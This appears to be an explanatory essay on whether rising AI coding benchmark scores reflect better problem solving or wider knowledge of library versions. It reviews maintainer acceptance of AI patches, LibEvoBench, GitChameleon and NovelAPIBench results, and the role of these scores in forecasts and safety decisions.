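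### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A model can pass a benchmark's tests with code that no project would want. METR therefore had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench, review 296 AI-written patches as if they were real submissions, without telling them where the patches came from. The models that wrote the patches were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

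They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their main code. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test scores. METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review.

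*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a stronger conclusion from the same data. It argues that merge rates didn't rise after early 2025, and that models had therefore not improved at programming for more than a year. If that were right, something other than better problem solving would have to explain much of the rise in benchmark scores during 2025.

The author compared three ways of drawing a line through the merge rates. To test each one, the author fitted the line to four of the five models, predicted the merge rate of the fifth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and its square root is roughly the typical error in percentage points.

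| Line through the merge rates | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step up, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Flat throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The flat line does best, but only by about a point, which is very weak evidence with five models. With so few points, the method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage, because predicting Claude 3.5 Sonnet requires fitting a slope to four models from 2025 and extending it back to mid-2024. Each merge rate is also uncertain. A rate of 30 percent on 95 tasks has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Taken literally, the flat line would also rule out the step up in late 2024 that the author sees in the plot. The data don't show a clear rise during 2025, but they are too weak to show that progress stopped.

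One commenter on the post objected that three of the five models were Sonnets, Anthropic's mid-range line, and expected a clearer trend from each company's best models. METR's figures give this some support. With all five models, the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, which removed GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. GPT-5 had been noticeably weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

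The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also suggest progress that the merge rate doesn't show. The merge rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But on many tasks where the older model failed the tests, the newer one passed them and fell short only on code quality, so it had improved at making the program work. A flat merge rate also isn't evidence of exposure in particular, since a model that had memorized the original fix could often get it past a reviewer too.

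The sample also ends just before a jump that many programmers noticed. Willison (2026) called GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in the last weeks of 2025, an "inflection point" that opened up much harder coding problems. According to the post, however, people had made similar claims throughout 2025, and nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for the newer models. The closest later evidence is probably the Remote Labor Index, where people also judge whether the work is acceptable. Its rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent makes a long plateau after 2025 very unlikely, although few of its projects resemble a repair to scikit-learn.

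## The case that knowing newer libraries is itself progress

The two arguments above treat library knowledge and problem solving as competing explanations for a higher score. A third view counts both as progress, because people use coding models to get working software. A programmer who knows the current version of Django finishes a website sooner than an equally clever one who hasn't looked at it since 2019, and an employer would pay for the difference. On this view, a newer model that scores higher because it knows newer libraries is a real improvement for its users, and that part of the gain shouldn't be subtracted as a distortion.

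This defence covers library coverage but not contamination.

Knowledge and problem solving are also hard to separate in practice, because some of what looks like debugging skill is knowledge of particular facts about libraries. For example, NumPy's `reshape` usually returns a new view of the same data instead of a copy, so changing one array can change another. A programmer who knows this will suspect it when numbers change for no visible reason and may find the fault in a minute, while one who doesn't could reason without error for an hour and still be looking in the wrong place.

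### Gaps that a model doesn't notice

Cipollone and colleagues argue that remembering a name like `np.trapezoid` is worth more to an agent than the few seconds it would take to look it up. They argue that even an agent writes hundreds of API calls per file in a single pass, and opens the documentation or the installed library only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge. A model that doesn't know an API has changed often falls back on a familiar one that still works, so nothing prompts it to search.

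PyTorch has a good example. Attention is the calculation by which a language model works out how much each token in a text should influence the others. Programmers used to write it out themselves, and PyTorch 2.0 added a single function for it:

```python
# Written out by hand
weights = torch.softmax(q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) / math.sqrt(q.size(-1)), dim=-1)
out = weights @ v

# Built in since PyTorch 2.0
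out = F.scaled_dot_product_attention(q, k, v)
```

The handwritten version and the built-in function give the same results apart from rounding. But the handwritten version stores a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which is 100 million entries for a text of 10,000 tokens, and the built-in function can often avoid storing it. An agent that can use only the older method gets no error and passes its tests, but the project's owner is left with slower code that uses more memory.

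Cipollone and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and asked it to fill in 16,444 missing PyTorch calls. Every prompt named the library version, and the model had room to reason before answering, but it never used the tool. In the main runs, without the tool or extended reasoning, it had got roughly a fifth of such calls wrong, so there was presumably much it could have looked up. The instruction to output only the missing code may have discouraged searching. The model also couldn't run code, and the researchers leave tests of complete agents to future work.

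Records of real work also give the argument some support. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) analysed 557 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The agents read or searched documentation 1,615 times, but an API reference only 37 times. They mostly read their own working notes and instruction files written for agents. After 2,034 failures, such as a failing test or a tool error, the agent's first move was to read documentation in 109 cases, read code in 631 and simply try again in 404.

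These counts cover files in the project's own repository. They exclude websites and docstrings, where an agent would find most of what it needs to know about NumPy. Agents can also look up a function by reading code. The records therefore show that agents seldom open API references kept with the project, but not how often they rely on memory alone.

### Library knowledge goes out of date

One reply to this view is that knowledge of a library version loses value as maintainers release new ones, whereas skill at tracing a fault keeps its value. To see the effect in the earlier 100-task example, suppose three models are equally good at problem solving and, as before, succeed on 70 percent of tasks with old functions, 65 percent of tasks with newer functions that their training data cover, and 20 percent of tasks with functions released too late for that data to cover. The benchmark's publishers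 then replace its 40 tasks on functions from 2025 with tasks on functions from 2027.

| End of training data | Score with 2025 functions | Score with 2027 functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 | 50 |
| 2026 | 68 | 50 |
| 2028 | 70 | 68 |

When the benchmark changes, the middle model loses its whole advantage. Its successor then beats it by 18 points, the same margin by which the middle model beat its own predecessor. This could go on for decades, with each model scoring 18 points higher than the last on the current benchmark without being any better at problem solving. Developers have to renew this kind of advantage with every model, whereas an improvement in problem solving would carry over to the next set of libraries.

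Real decay is probably slower than in the table. Most of the APIs that projects call are stable, and many projects stay on old versions for years. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files in which Python projects list the libraries they need. For PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, the versions in use spanned nearly the whole release history, and many were several years old. A model that knows the 2025 releases well should therefore be useful to many projects in 2028. Projects that stay on old versions also gain little from a model that knows this month's release.

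Library knowledge can also accumulate for a while. A model trained on both `np.trapz` and its newer name, `np.trapezoid`, can move a project from one to the other, which would be harder for a model trained only on the new name. Someone who always switches to the newest model may hardly notice this knowledge going out of date, because the developer keeps renewing it. Outdated knowledge matters more to a company that runs the same model on its own computers for two years.

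### What an agent can read, it needn't remember

Library knowledge is also worth less where an agent can read the documentation. In March 2025, Willison advised programmers to choose "boring technology", meaning tools that have been around for a while, partly because models were more likely to know them. A common worry was that models would push everyone towards such tools and make it harder for better new ones to catch on. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, Willison (2026) changed his mind, doubting that this worry still held for the latest models (those since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, from November 2025) in a good coding agent.

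His best evidence comes from tools he had just written, such as Showboat and Rodney, which were too new for the models to have learned about. He first tells the agent to run each tool with `--help`, which prints its instructions, and he reports excellent results. Newer models can read a lot of documentation before they start work.

This is one experienced programmer's account, and he told the agent what to read. The model therefore didn't have to detect a gap in its own knowledge, which is the step that Cipollone and colleagues think goes wrong, so the two accounts are compatible. Reading can replace recall when a person or an error message points out the gap, but it is less reliable when nothing does. Some projects now try to provide that prompt themselves by publishing official "skills", which are instructions that help an agent use their software. Willison lists Remotion, Supabase, Vercel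 and Prisma among them.

Looking something up can also produce the wrong answer. *BeyondSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on more than bug fixes within one project, describes a recurring problem with web search in which an agent finds a pattern that is correct for a newer version of a library but wrong for the version the project uses. An agent that already knew the library's history would be more likely to notice the mismatch.

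Willison treats which tools a model recommends as a separate question. He cites a study in which Edwin Ong and Alex Vikati prompted Claude Code more than 2,000 times. It often preferred to build features itself, but when it chose existing products, GitHub Actions, Stripe and shadcn/ui had a "near monopoly" in their categories. It strongly favoured particular tools, though not necessarily old ones, since shadcn/ui dates from 2023. A model may never suggest a new library, even if it could help a programmer use it well.

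### Three questions for one score

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different things of the same number. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply ideas from psychological testing to machine learning. On their account, validity belongs to the conclusion that someone draws from a score, and a test can't be valid or invalid by itself. They write the relation as

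$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where *M(F)* is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* stands for additional assumptions and *I* is the conclusion. Broader conclusions need stronger assumptions.

The first two models in the table scored 50 and 68 on the benchmark with 2025 functions. A reader could use those scores to choose a model for today's work, predict how the models will do on a private or future library, or estimate how fast general ability is rising.

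| What the reader wants to know | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in 100 like the benchmark's | 50 | 68 | 18 |
| Tasks solved in 100 on a private library, without documentation | 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| Percentage solved on functions both models know well | 70 | 70 | 0 |

A team choosing a model today can count the whole gain, as long as its work resembles the benchmark, because it makes no difference to the team whether the model remembered a function or worked it out.

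A bank with a private library gets almost none of the gain. Neither model saw the library in training, just as the old one never saw the 2025 functions, so each solves about 20 tasks in 100. The newer model might do slightly better if the bank's programmers follow recent conventions, because its guesses at names and parameters would be closer. Both models would probably solve more tasks if given the library's documentation, but knowing the 2025 releases would still give the newer one little advantage.

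Anyone who uses the scores to measure the growth of general ability would be badly misled. The two models' training data end two years apart, so a straight line through their scores rises 9 points a year and reaches 86 for the model with data to 2028, but that model scores 70. Once a model knows the 2025 functions as well as the old ones, better coverage can't raise its score on this benchmark any further.

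Freiesleben and Zezulka use the term "construct irrelevance" for cases where something a test isn't meant to measure affects its scores. Library knowledge is irrelevant in this sense if the test is meant to measure general ability, but relevant if the test is meant to find the most useful programmer. So two people can agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether its gain is progress.

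In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who designed the first ARC test, argued that tests of general ability should leave out "crystallized" abilities, which come from experience, and focus on abilities that make it possible to acquire new skills. He also wanted the tasks to be unknown to both the system and its developers. This strict standard still allows tests of programming. A model would get no credit for knowing the latest PyTorch release, but it would get substantial credit for quickly learning an unfamiliar library from its manual.

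### Forecasts

The difference matters most when someone extends a trend into the future. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data on METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete about half the time.

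In a later update, the AI Futures Project gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *U*<sub>0</sub>, the milestone needs *U*\* and the doubling time is *D*, the wait is

$$T = D \log_2\frac{U^{*}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months, which puts the milestone about 21 months away. If some of the recent growth came from a one-time improvement in library coverage and the lasting doubling time is seven months, the wait becomes about 30 months.

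Uplift is a better basis for this forecast than a benchmark score because it counts library knowledge only as far as it speeds up real work, but it's much harder to measure. The forecasters cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed was too low, and a survey of Anthropic employees whose answers averaged 4. They changed methods mainly because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to the milestone, not because of library knowledge. Their larger model assumes that progress from data keeps pace with progress from algorithms, and one of them, Eli Lifland, guesses that modelling data separately would push the dates back a little.

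A trend in coding scores that reflects both knowledge and problem solving may also shift when developers train models differently. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) found that knowledge questions called for larger models than coding tasks did, even with the same proportion of relevant training data. If recalling library functions works like answering those questions, a move to smaller models could slow the gains from library knowledge while the gains from problem solving continued.

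### Safety decisions

Developers also use coding scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that these results inform decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. Leading models' scores on one of those tests, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but OpenAI now estimates that about 30 percent of the test's tasks are broken.

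Library knowledge should count in full when assessing the risk that someone could use a model to attack widely used software today. A model that can break into a website because it remembers the details of the current Django release is as dangerous as one that works them out, so discounting its score as "only exposure" would be a serious mistake.

If a model scores low because it lacks knowledge, that offers little reassurance, since an attacker can paste in the documentation or wait for the next model. Closed-book tests can therefore understate what a model could do in practice. Developers worried about attacks on unfamiliar private systems need tests on code the model has never seen. To plan when stronger safeguards must be ready, they also need to know how much of the recent rise in scores will continue.

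One precaution is not to rely on coding scores alone. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) combines six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, public evidence of how AI performs in the real world, and information from companies about their own use of agents. In one of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without its source code. Current agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

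## How knowledge of a library version depends on training data

Better library coverage can raise a coding score only if models do worse on versions that appear less in their training data. This is true of a single name such as `np.trapezoid`, but one name doesn't show how large the effect is across a library or how long it lasts after a release. In the most thorough measurement so far, LibEvoBench (June 2026), Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models on about 124,000 questions about PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and compared results for APIs that had changed with results for APIs that hadn't.

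### Three tests of memory

The library versions are those that public GitHub projects most often require, and the questions about them come in three kinds.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must supply | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calling | Code from a real project with one call missing | The call | 29,667 |
| API identification | A module's name and a description of the API | The API's name | 39,665 |
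| Signature recall | The API's full name and the library version | All its parameters | 55,094 |

For API calling, the researchers took code from projects that specify an exact library version, so the right answer is the call that the original programmer used with that version. In one question, a program announces what it is about to do and the next line is incomplete:

```python
print("Compiling model ...")
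model = torch.____          # answer: torch.compile
```

In some runs, the model also gets a description of the missing API with the name blanked out. In API identification, the model gets the description without the code. For example, it has to complete `scipy.fft.____` with the name of the inverse fast Hankel transform, which is `ifht`.

Signature recall demands the most detail. Its score combines *P*, the share of the model's parameters that are right, with *R*, the share of the true parameters that the model lists:

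$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In PyTorch 2.3, the `LinearReLU` component takes four parameters. A model that lists three of them and nothing else has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.75, so it scores 0.86.

The 13 models were five from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5), three of Google's Gemini Flash models, two of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In the main runs, they had no tools and no thinking budget, which is an allowance for text a model writes to itself before answering. Cipollone and colleagues tracked 11,386 distinct APIs. They give the benchmark's size as more than 16,000 because they count an API once for each task that uses it.

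### Stable APIs as a control

If a model answers fewer questions correctly about a recent release of PyTorch than about an old one, the cause may be weaker knowledge of the recent release or harder code in the projects that use it.

Stable APIs help to separate these explanations. Within one release, questions about stable and evolving APIs share the same release date, the same distance from the model's training cutoff and the same form of prompt. If newer projects were harder in general, scores would fall on both. The useful quantity is therefore the gap between them at each version *v*,

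$$G(v) = S(v) - E(v)$$

where *S* is the score on stable APIs and *E* the score on evolving ones.

Stable scores stayed nearly flat from the oldest versions to the newest. Evolving scores started fairly close to them but fell for more recent versions. On PyTorch, the gap between GPT-5.1's stable and evolving scores grew from 7.5 points at the oldest version to 24.8 at the newest.

The flat scores on stable APIs are also evidence against one kind of contamination, in which models reproduce memorized project files. Some of these GitHub projects are probably in the models' training data, and older projects have had more time to be included. If models were reproducing memorized files, they would score higher on older projects even when the missing API had not changed.

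The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. These are GPT-5.1's scores on PyTorch, averaged over versions:

| Task | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calling, with a description | 76.3 | 66.6 | 9.7 |
| API identification | 83.6 | 54.8 | 28.8 |
| Signature recall | 83.9 | 63.0 | 20.9 |

The gap is smallest in real code, where the surrounding lines help identify the missing API and somebody actually used that API. Coding benchmarks resemble this task more than the other two, so 9.7 points is probably the best estimate of how much weak coverage lowers performance in practice.

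Cipollone and colleagues describe the deficit on evolving APIs as consistent across libraries and tasks, but there were exceptions on NumPy. When filling in NumPy calls in real code, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 72.3 percent of the evolving APIs right and 65.9 percent of the stable ones, and the smallest Qwen model showed a similar reversal, though the newest models in the study showed the usual gap. The researchers also repeated the identification and signature tests with three of the models on Django, Transformers (a library for running language models) and aiohttp (a library for web requests), and found the same pattern.

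### Before and after the training cutoff

Some of the library versions came out after some of the models' training cutoffs, which might be the only reason scores fall for recent versions. To check, Cipollone and colleagues compared each version's release date with the tested model's published cutoff and grouped the releases into ten-month periods. For models whose cutoff fell within the range of release dates, evolving scores dropped by 4.8 points across the periods before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

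Scores don't drop sharply after the cutoff, because an evolving API isn't necessarily new. If PyTorch added a function partway through the period, that function counts as evolving in every later version. A model whose training data ended a year before the latest version may still use the function correctly.

Three models had cutoffs after the release of every version in the benchmark: GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (December 2025). They still had a gap at the oldest releases and a larger one towards the newest.

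The researchers conclude that a model's knowledge of a library version depends more on how much code using that version existed at training time than on whether the version came out before the training cutoff. When a new version of PyTorch comes out, hardly any programs use it. Programmers adopt it over the following years, and their code, questions and tutorials give later models more to learn from. A model trained a few months after the release may have seen little more than the release notes.

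Stable scores would stay flat whether or not nearness to the cutoff is the cause, because a stable API also exists in all the older versions, so a model can answer correctly about a release it has never read about. This weakens their argument that stable scores would also fall if nearness were the cause. The three models with late cutoffs are much better evidence for their conclusion.

If the conclusion is right, a later cutoff improves coverage of older library versions as well as those released since the previous model. Newer data could then help with more tasks than expected from release dates alone, although the extra benefit should shrink as a version ages.

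### Other reasons changed APIs may be harder

Outsiders can't count how many examples of each version a model was trained on, so they have to infer the role of accumulated code from the curves. Changed APIs could also be harder for reasons that newer data wouldn't fix.

The stable group contains the same functions at every version, but the evolving group changes. At the oldest version, it contains functions that maintainers later changed or removed. At the newest, it also contains functions added in between. A mature library already has the functions that most people need, so later additions may be more specialised, and there can be little public code that uses a specialised API, however old it is. If this explains part of the fall, the cause is still a lack of training examples, but waiting another year won't produce many more.

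A changed API also has more than one correct form, so a model may mix them up, as models did with Svelte 4 and Svelte 5, even if its training data covers each form well. Maintainers often change a signature by adding a parameter, which gives the model more to recall.

The 1.4 million PyTorch calls that the researchers collected from public projects could help separate these explanations, because they allow a comparison of common and rare functions that appeared in the same release. If the accumulated-code explanation is right, the common functions should be much easier for models.

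Limited general ability seems a less likely explanation. The three Qwen3.5 models learned from the same training data, but the largest has about eleven times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest.

| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

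The larger models did better on both groups, but their scores on the evolving group fell from version to version at almost the same rate as the smaller models' scores. At least in this family, larger models knew more, but model size didn't change which versions they knew best.

### What extra reasoning can recover

A model that can't remember a function might still work out its name from the names of related ones. To see how much this helps, Cipollone and colleagues repeated the PyTorch tests on three models with a thinking budget.

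| Model | Thinking budget | Gap at oldest version | Gap at newest version | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 7.5 | 24.8 | 17.3 |
| | Yes | 5.2 | 21.7 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 7.5 | 20.2 | 12.7 |
| | Yes | 5.5 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 5.6 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| | Yes | 4.7 | 10.9 | 6.2 |

Reasoning raised scores overall and helped somewhat more on evolving APIs. For GPT-5.1, it closed 3.1 points of the 24.8-point gap at the newest version, about an eighth. But the gap grew by nearly the same amount with and without reasoning. This is some of the most direct evidence that longer reasoning doesn't make up for missing training coverage, at least when the model can't run code or look anything up.

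Telling models which library version to use hardly helped. On evolving APIs in real PyTorch code, adding the version number raised accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered it by 0.1 for Sonnet 4.6. With a thinking budget, the gains were 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points, respectively. Giving the models a description of the API typically raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

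Cipollone and colleagues call the models "version-oblivious" for this reason. The label may be a little harsh, because this test scores only the API's name. Most names stay the same across many versions, so the right answer is often the same whatever the version.

### What the wrong answers look like

The researchers knew which APIs existed in each version, so they could sort wrong answers automatically. Suppose the right answer is `np.trapezoid` in NumPy 2.4. The last column shows how often GPT-5.1 gave each kind of answer when asked to identify evolving PyTorch APIs.

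| Kind of answer | Example | GPT-5.1 on PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | `np.trapezoid` | 54.8% |
| Wrong, but exists in this version | `np.diff` | 10.0% |
| Exists only in another version | `np.trapz` | 0.4% |
| Not found in any version studied | `np.integrate` | 34.2% |

The researchers say that models mostly confuse real APIs with one another and seldom invent them. GPT-5.1 fit this pattern on NumPy, where it gave a wrong but real name twice as often as an invented one. On PyTorch, invented names were more common, as the table shows. One would expect a model to invent a name when it has read little about an API and is guessing from the library's naming conventions.

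Models often recall parameters from the wrong version of a library, though they rarely do this with names. When GPT-5.1 listed the parameters of PyTorch functions whose signatures had changed, 12.2 percent of its answers belonged to a different version and another 26.3 percent had never appeared in any recorded signature. (A few of the second group may be valid, since some functions accept parameters that their signatures don't list.) In NumPy, an example of using a parameter from the wrong version would be passing the old `newshape` parameter to `np.reshape` in version 2.4. In real code, only 0.8 percent of GPT-5.1's parameters came from another version, probably because a call needs just a few parameters and the model can leave out the ones it is unsure of. A model can therefore misremember a signature and still write a working call most of the time.

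### GitChameleon 2.0 runs the code

LibEvoBench checks names and parameters but doesn't run the model's code, so a model could lose points for an unusual solution that works or gain points for using a correct name in a broken program. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by installing the exact library version for each problem and running hidden tests on the model's code.

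They spent about 350 hours writing 328 Python problems from the change logs of 26 libraries. Each problem turns on a documented change and names the version to use. One asks for a violin plot, a kind of chart, with its smoothing scaled to 1.5 in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn:

```python
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw=1.5)         # GPT-4o mini
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)  # current parameter
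```

GPT-4o mini used the `bw` parameter, which seaborn had deprecated, so its answer failed. On another problem, which involved the website-building library Flask 3.0.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a way of customising output that Flask had already removed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used the new one.

Most of the large models solved 48 to 51 percent of the problems in one attempt. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 55.2 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 43.6 percent. Misra and colleagues report no results for models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which would probably do better.

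These failures can't all come from versions missing from the models' training data. The problems use library versions from 2014 to 2023, which the researchers chose to fall within the training periods of most of the models. The training data presumably covered several versions of each library, but the models had trouble writing code for the one requested.

Models scored highest on GitChameleon, at 55 to 65 percent, when a function had kept its name but behaved differently. They scored lowest, at 25 to 50 percent, when the problem involved a feature introduced in a particular version. This fits the idea that coverage in the training data matters, because a new feature often comes with a name that the model must have seen in training. But the problems may also differ in difficulty, and GitChameleon has no problems on stable APIs to serve as a control.

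Scores varied little with release year from 2021 to 2023, which seems to conflict with LibEvoBench. Part of the reason may be that programmers had a year or more to write code for most of these versions before the newer models' training ended. The test is also too small to detect a decline as modest as LibEvoBench's 4.8-point fall before the cutoff. Even with 80 problems in each year, a score near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 5.6 points, and the difference between two years would have one of about 8.

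In Misra and colleagues' comparison by library, all settings did very well on NumPy, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of code that uses it. Scores on Django and Flask were noticeably lower. The researchers suggest that web frameworks may have more complex abstractions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data coverage either.

Step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results here too. A few models improved when asked to reason before answering, but GPT-4.1 slipped from 48.5 to 47.9 percent and OpenAI's o1 fell from 51.2 to 41.2. Giving models new information helped much more reliably. GPT-4.1 reached 58.5 percent with relevant documentation, and 63.4 percent when it was shown the error from a failed test and allowed to try again.

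Across about a dozen models, Misra and colleagues also found that GitChameleon scores had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on SWE-bench, which tests repository repair, but only 0.13 with scores on LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems. These figures are rough because the sample is so small, but they are what one would expect if contest problems need little library knowledge and repository repair needs more.

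### The earlier evidence from VersiCode

Wu and colleagues found that models scored lower on more recently released library versions in VersiCode, a benchmark of more than 300 Python libraries and over 2,000 versions. They hid an API's name in a piece of code, asked models to restore it exactly, and compared the scores by release year from 2015 to 2023.

This result alone couldn't show that coverage caused the decline, because the newer code might have been harder for other reasons. The decline remained when the comparison included only APIs that had just been added or were about to be removed, but this left few examples for each year.

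Another VersiCode finding seems to conflict with this, since most models did better on APIs that were newly added or about to be removed than on those carried over from the previous version. Wu and colleagues suggest that changes get extra attention in documentation and programmers' discussions. The two benchmarks also classify APIs differently. VersiCode counts an API as an addition only in the version that introduced it, whereas LibEvoBench counts it as evolving throughout. A function can be discussed heavily when it is first released and then appear in little code for the next two years.

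Stating the version made almost no difference in 2024 either. In a smaller set of problems where Wu and colleagues ran the code, GPT-4o supplied a working name 71.15 percent of the time when given the version number and 71.01 percent without it.

### Benchmarks for a single framework

Running the same closed-book test on each new model would show how quickly new models learn about changes to one framework. The *LLM Benchmark* that SpacetimeDB's developers made for their database is set up to do something similar. It runs model-written code against the database and has a page for each model's pass rate over time, but the page has no results yet.

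SvelteBench comes closer. According to Svelte Themes' *Svelte Bench*, it has models write Svelte components and runs automated tests on them. Results from May 2025 cover seven models, with ten attempts at each of nine tests. But in that run the models had a short guide to Svelte 5, so they didn't have to rely only on what they had learned in training.

The version of GPT-4o in the test dates from August 2024, two months before Svelte 5 came out, yet when given the guide it passed 77 of 80 attempts on eight of the nine tests. The ninth apparently concerns `$inspect`, a rune that prints a value whenever it changes, and all seven models failed it on every attempt. The guide explains runes such as `$state`, `$derived` and `$effect` but omits `$inspect`. The models seem to have relied on the guide and had no reliable memory of what it left out. A faulty test would produce the same result, and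 rerunning it with `$inspect` added to the guide could help show which explanation is right.

By December 2025, about fourteen months after Svelte 5's release, Khromov was describing one model's code for it as perfect. This suggests that at least one model had caught up, but it doesn't show whether newer training data or better problem solving was responsible.

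## What happens when models are given the documentation

An open-book test gives an older model knowledge it may lack. In the earlier hypothetical benchmark, the old model solves 50 of 100 tasks from memory and the new one solves 68. Suppose both repeat the tasks with the relevant documentation. If they score 70 and 71, nearly all of the old model's 18-point deficit came from less exposure to the libraries in training. If they score 55 and 73, the new model is better at turning the same information into working code. The gap between the models matters more than either score, because documentation usually helps both.

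This reasoning only works if the documentation contains what the old model lacks, the model reads it, and the tasks are hard enough that the two models don't both get perfect scores. Documentation can also supply more than newer training data would. A model whose training data covers ten thousand functions still has to pick one, whereas a prompt that contains a single function's manual page shows the model which one to use.

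### Functions that a model demonstrably doesn't know

In *Diagnosing Knowledge Gaps in LLM Tool Use*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind so far, with a benchmark called NovelAPIBench. For most of its 21 Python libraries, they compared the last release up to December 1, 2023 with the newest release available when they built the benchmark. For NumPy, these were versions 1.26.2 and 2.4.4. A program listed the public functions, classes and methods in both releases and picked out those that were new or had different parameters. Filtering these left 2,600 candidates.

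GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then helped to write documentation for each API and tasks that require it. The task text describes what the code should do but never names the API. One task uses `pd.col`, which pandas, a library for working with tables, introduced in version 3.0. It lets a programmer refer to a column before saying which table the column belongs to. Here is a simpler use of it, which marks trips longer than half an hour:

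```python
# New in pandas 3.0
trips.assign(long_trip=pd.col("seconds") > 1800)

# Works in older versions too
trips.assign(long_trip=lambda t: t["seconds"] > 1800)
```

A function's release date can't prove that a model doesn't know it, because the function may have come out before the model's training data ended, or the model may guess its name from related ones. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the model each task three times without documentation and kept only the tasks it failed all three times. They also required GPT-5-mini to solve each task at least once in three attempts with full documentation, which removed tasks that were broken or too hard. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model that Alibaba released in 2024, this left 1,670 tasks on 856 APIs.

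The model's code passes only if it calls the intended API. The older `lambda` line above would fail, even though it produces the same column as `pd.col`. So the test measures whether a model can use a particular new function, and a model that fails may still have written code that a user would be happy with.

### Examples help more than explanations

Liu and colleagues put different parts of the documentation in the prompt and measured how many tasks Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved in one attempt.

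| Documentation supplied | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Description of behaviour | 3.2% |
| Name only | 20.4% |
| Signature (name and parameters) | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

The descriptions hardly helped, despite a median length of 292 words. A model can be given an exact description of what a function does and still fail to write the call, as with `np.trapezoid`. An example shows the name and arguments in a working call. Examples had a smaller lead over signatures for functions whose parameters had changed, at 61.2 percent to 58.8, perhaps because an example may not use the changed parameter.

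The figure for examples is probably a few points too high, because GPT-5-mini used the same examples when it wrote the tasks. When Liu and colleagues generated fresh ones, the score fell from 67.8 to 61.0 percent on the 1,617 tasks where they could compare the two, still well above the 44.5 percent for signatures on those tasks.

With everything supplied, the model solved 86.0 percent of the easy tasks, 66.9 percent of the medium tasks and 44.4 percent of the hard ones. An easy task typically needs about three lines around a direct call, while a hard one needs about fifteen to build a larger feature around the function. The documentation is just as complete for the hard tasks, so most of this decline must come from the difficulty of writing the rest of the code.

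### The cost of having to search

In those runs, the prompt contained the documentation for the right API. In another set of runs, a search program searched a collection covering many APIs in the same field and picked the five passages that best matched the task. With all types of documentation available, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 71.4 to 51.0 percent.

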